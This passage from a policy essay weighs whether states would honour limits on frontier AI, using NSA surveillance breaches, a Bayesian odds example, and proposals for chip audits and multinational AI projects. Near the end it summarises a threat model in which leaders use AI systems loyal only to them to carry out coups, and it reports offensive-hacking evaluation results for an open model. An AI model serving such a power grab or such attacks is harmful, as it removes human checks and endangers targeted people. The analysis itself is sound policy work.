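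The domestic cases are the most detailed because judges could see the files. When the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court allowed the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, it required analysts to have reasonable suspicion about a number before searching for it. In early 2009 the government told the court that the agency had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this safeguard had "never functioned effectively". In 2011 Judge John Bates found that the NSA's upstream collection was picking up tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year and that part of it was unconstitutional. He added that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme.

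Much of this was probably confusion rather than deceit, and the government itself reported both problems to the court, which then imposed tighter rules. So agencies broke binding rules that protected their own citizens, but those citizens, unlike foreigners, had a judge who could see the files and correct the agencies.

Canada is a partial exception. Navarrete and Buchan recount that in 2008 its Federal Court refused to authorise the country's intelligence service to spy abroad because the operation would violate other states' sovereignty. In 2013 the court found that the service had later obtained warrants without revealing that it would ask Five Eyes partners to do some of the interception. Parliament changed the law in 2015 so that judges could approve operations abroad whatever foreign law said. Both the partners' help and the new law weakened a check that had protected foreign states.

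### How much five breaches should count

A run of breaches is more or less damning depending on how closely the breaches are connected. This example uses Bayes's rule with invented numbers to show how much difference this makes.

Suppose there are two kinds of government. An evasive one breaks an agreed rule whenever doing so is useful and likely to stay secret. A faithful one tries to keep its rules and breaks them only by mistake or in an emergency. At the start an observer thinks that each description is equally likely to fit a certain government, so the odds are 1 to 1. The observer also thinks that a breach would come to light in a given programme 60 per cent of the time if the government is evasive and 30 per cent of the time if it is faithful. The rule is:

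new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if evasive ÷ chance of the evidence if faithful)

Each breach therefore doubles the odds that the government is evasive. Five independent breaches multiply them by 32. If all five came from one cause, such as a single misreading of the law, together they only double the odds. In a middle case, the first breach would double the odds and each later one would multiply them by 1.2.

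| How the observer treats the evidence | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the government is evasive |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent breaches | 32 | 97% |
| Five breaches, partly connected | 4.1 | 81% |
| Five breaches with one cause | 2 | 67% |
| Five acts of ordinary spying | 1.3 | 57% |

The last row shows the objection from tolerance in numbers. It is based on the assumption that, given the means, 95 per cent of evasive governments and 90 per cent of faithful ones would spy on a foreign minister. Even a long list of cases then changes the estimate only a little.

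An observer who initially saw a 20 per cent chance that the government was evasive would raise that estimate to 89 per cent after five independent breaches, but only to 33 per cent if all five had the same cause.

The NSA's real breaches fall between these extremes. The problems of 2009 and 2011 should not count as two independent events, because both arose in the same agency from complicated systems that few of its staff fully understood. The eavesdropping through UNSCOM, the surge in surveillance before the Iraq vote and the spying on Guterres span more than 25 years and several presidents. A single mistake cannot explain all three, though a lasting belief among American officials that UN privileges do not bind their spies might. That belief would be worrying in itself, but it would be a better predictor of future spying on the UN than of cheating on an AI treaty.

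The example also shows why a clean record can mislead. If breaches by Chinese agencies seldom come to light, a government that evades its commitments is almost as likely to have no known breaches as one that keeps them, so a clean record should hardly change the estimate.

### Restraint

Governments have also held back from cyberattacks. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the Pentagon considered hacking Serbian computer networks, including those of banks, but limited its operations partly because of legal doubts, according to the *Washington Post*. In 2003, the Bush administration dropped a plan to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts by hacking the Iraqi financial system. The *New York Times* reported that officials feared the damage would spread to banks in other countries. In 2011, the Obama administration considered hacking Libya's air defence network before airstrikes began, but decided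 against it, partly for fear of setting a precedent that Russia or China might follow.

These accounts come largely from unnamed officials, who had some interest in making their governments look careful. The accounts are still plausible because the officials gave mostly selfish reasons for holding back. A government that worries about its own banks or about copycats will hold back only while the worry lasts. By January 2026, American commanders were openly describing how hackers had supported the raid on Caracas.

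Warnings about terrorist plots are better documented, because the recipients confirmed some of them. An American directive of 2015 requires intelligence agencies to warn people of an impending attempt to kill or seriously injure them, whatever their nationality. In December 2017 Vladimir Putin called Donald Trump to thank him for CIA information that had helped to stop an attack in St Petersburg, and two years later he thanked him for a similar warning. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia of a possible attack on a concert, although relations between the two countries were very poor. Gunmen killed more than 140 people at a Moscow concert hall later that month. American officials also said they had warned Iran before a bombing in Kerman in January 2024. Russia had warned the FBI in 2011 about one of the two men who later bombed the Boston Marathon.

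So agencies sometimes use an exclusive capability to protect foreigners, even in hostile countries. We could reasonably expect an AI club to warn outsiders about a dangerous flaw or an imminent biological attack. But such warnings require little sacrifice from the sender beyond some risk to its sources, so in the example above, a faithful government is only slightly more likely than an evasive one to send them. Giving up a useful attack is stronger evidence. If a faithful government were twice as likely to do so, one such decision would halve the odds that the government is evasive, offsetting the evidence from one breach.

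### What would be different about frontier AI

Amodei argues for a coalition of democracies because he thinks it would be dangerous to let autocracies lead in AI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that democracies secure an advantage in powerful AI and then share its benefits with a widening group of countries in return for their support. The record partly supports him, because courts, journalists and legislators in democracies exposed or corrected many of the abuses described above. But Ryan observes that Amodei's 2026 proposal treats universal participation as only a distant aspiration and mentions developing countries once, as recipients of benefits. Ryan contrasts this with the nuclear age, which produced a treaty and an inspectorate meant for rivals as well as friends.

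Inspectors could check some AI activities much more easily than interception. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of advanced chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people. One to three companies dominate many steps in the supply chain for those chips. He describes a scheme in which auditors send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip takes too long to return a solution, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. Belfield acknowledges that his plans would make much less sense if developers could train such systems with fewer chips or spread the work across many sites.

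An inspector cannot learn from the same audit what a chip is computing. Once a model exists, an agency could use it to break into a foreign ministry from a small part of an ordinary data centre. The history of interception is therefore a poor guide to whether states would obey limits on training models, where cheating would be visible, but a good guide to whether they would obey limits on using them. Biological weapons are also hard to inspect for, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on them for years. Ryan recalls that the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001 after a decade of negotiation.

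Belfield also proposes a project in which the United States would train frontier AI with allied governments and companies. Partners would have to know when a training run was due and how much computing power it needed, which would make secret runs harder. They could object, and could withdraw if Washington ignored them. He thinks this would make the project safer and more peaceful than a purely American one. But Washington would keep the final say and run the project's security, and he admits that East Asian allies could hardly leave while they depended on American defence. After the Second World War, the United States denied Britain and Canada access to the atomic bomb they had helped to build.

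The Five Eyes suggest a further weakness in the plan, because a group of allies could stop its leader from abusing members without protecting anyone else. The junior partners gained some protection for themselves, but most of the alliance's targets were outsiders, and the partners helped to spy on them.

Insiders exposed every interception programme in the 14 cases, and frontier AI could reduce the number of insiders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that leaders could replace soldiers, officials and engineers with AI systems loyal only to them. Leaders would then not have to persuade anyone, and there would be no one to refuse an order or warn the public. The danger would be greatest if a single project held the best systems. The paper is about coups inside a country and AI far more capable than today's, but its argument also applies to foreign espionage.

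Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests ways to help people keep raising warnings in a project run by the US government. Technical staff could raise concerns anonymously through a representative, whistleblowers would have stronger legal protection, and a board of experts with powers granted by Congress could block the training of a new model. These safeguards are sensible, but the warnings would go to Americans, and a foreign government would learn of them only if the Americans chose to tell it.

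Private companies build frontier AI, and many of their customers are foreign, so they have a commercial reason to resist uses that would frighten those customers away. The NSA did not depend on business from countries such as Guinea. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that AI companies' independence from government is already shrinking as developers wait for government approval before releasing models and intelligence agencies gain control over which models count as dangerous. He accepts that the security risks are real and wants independent evaluators to become better than the NSA at testing models, so that officials cannot claim to be the only experts. Such evaluators would help outsiders only if they could publish their findings.

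Frontier AI also has far more uses than a wiretap. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, warn that the leading states could copy sensitive data from countries that depend on their models, cut off service or demand worse terms of trade. They put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. Governments that tolerate espionage have never accepted that a foreign power may switch off the software in their hospitals, so their tolerance of espionage does not excuse such conduct. The June 2026 order showed that even allies face this risk. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, think the danger to national defences is mostly in the future, since basic security failings still explain most successful intrusions.

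Outsiders may not remain dependent. Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized powers to pool their chips, researchers and data and build frontier models together. Openly released models are another way out, though a weaker one for now. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model released in July 2026. It failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 hacking tasks, while the best closed models succeeded in about 20. On a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. A club that wanted to preserve its advantage would have to stop such models from spreading or deny everyone else the chips needed to train them.
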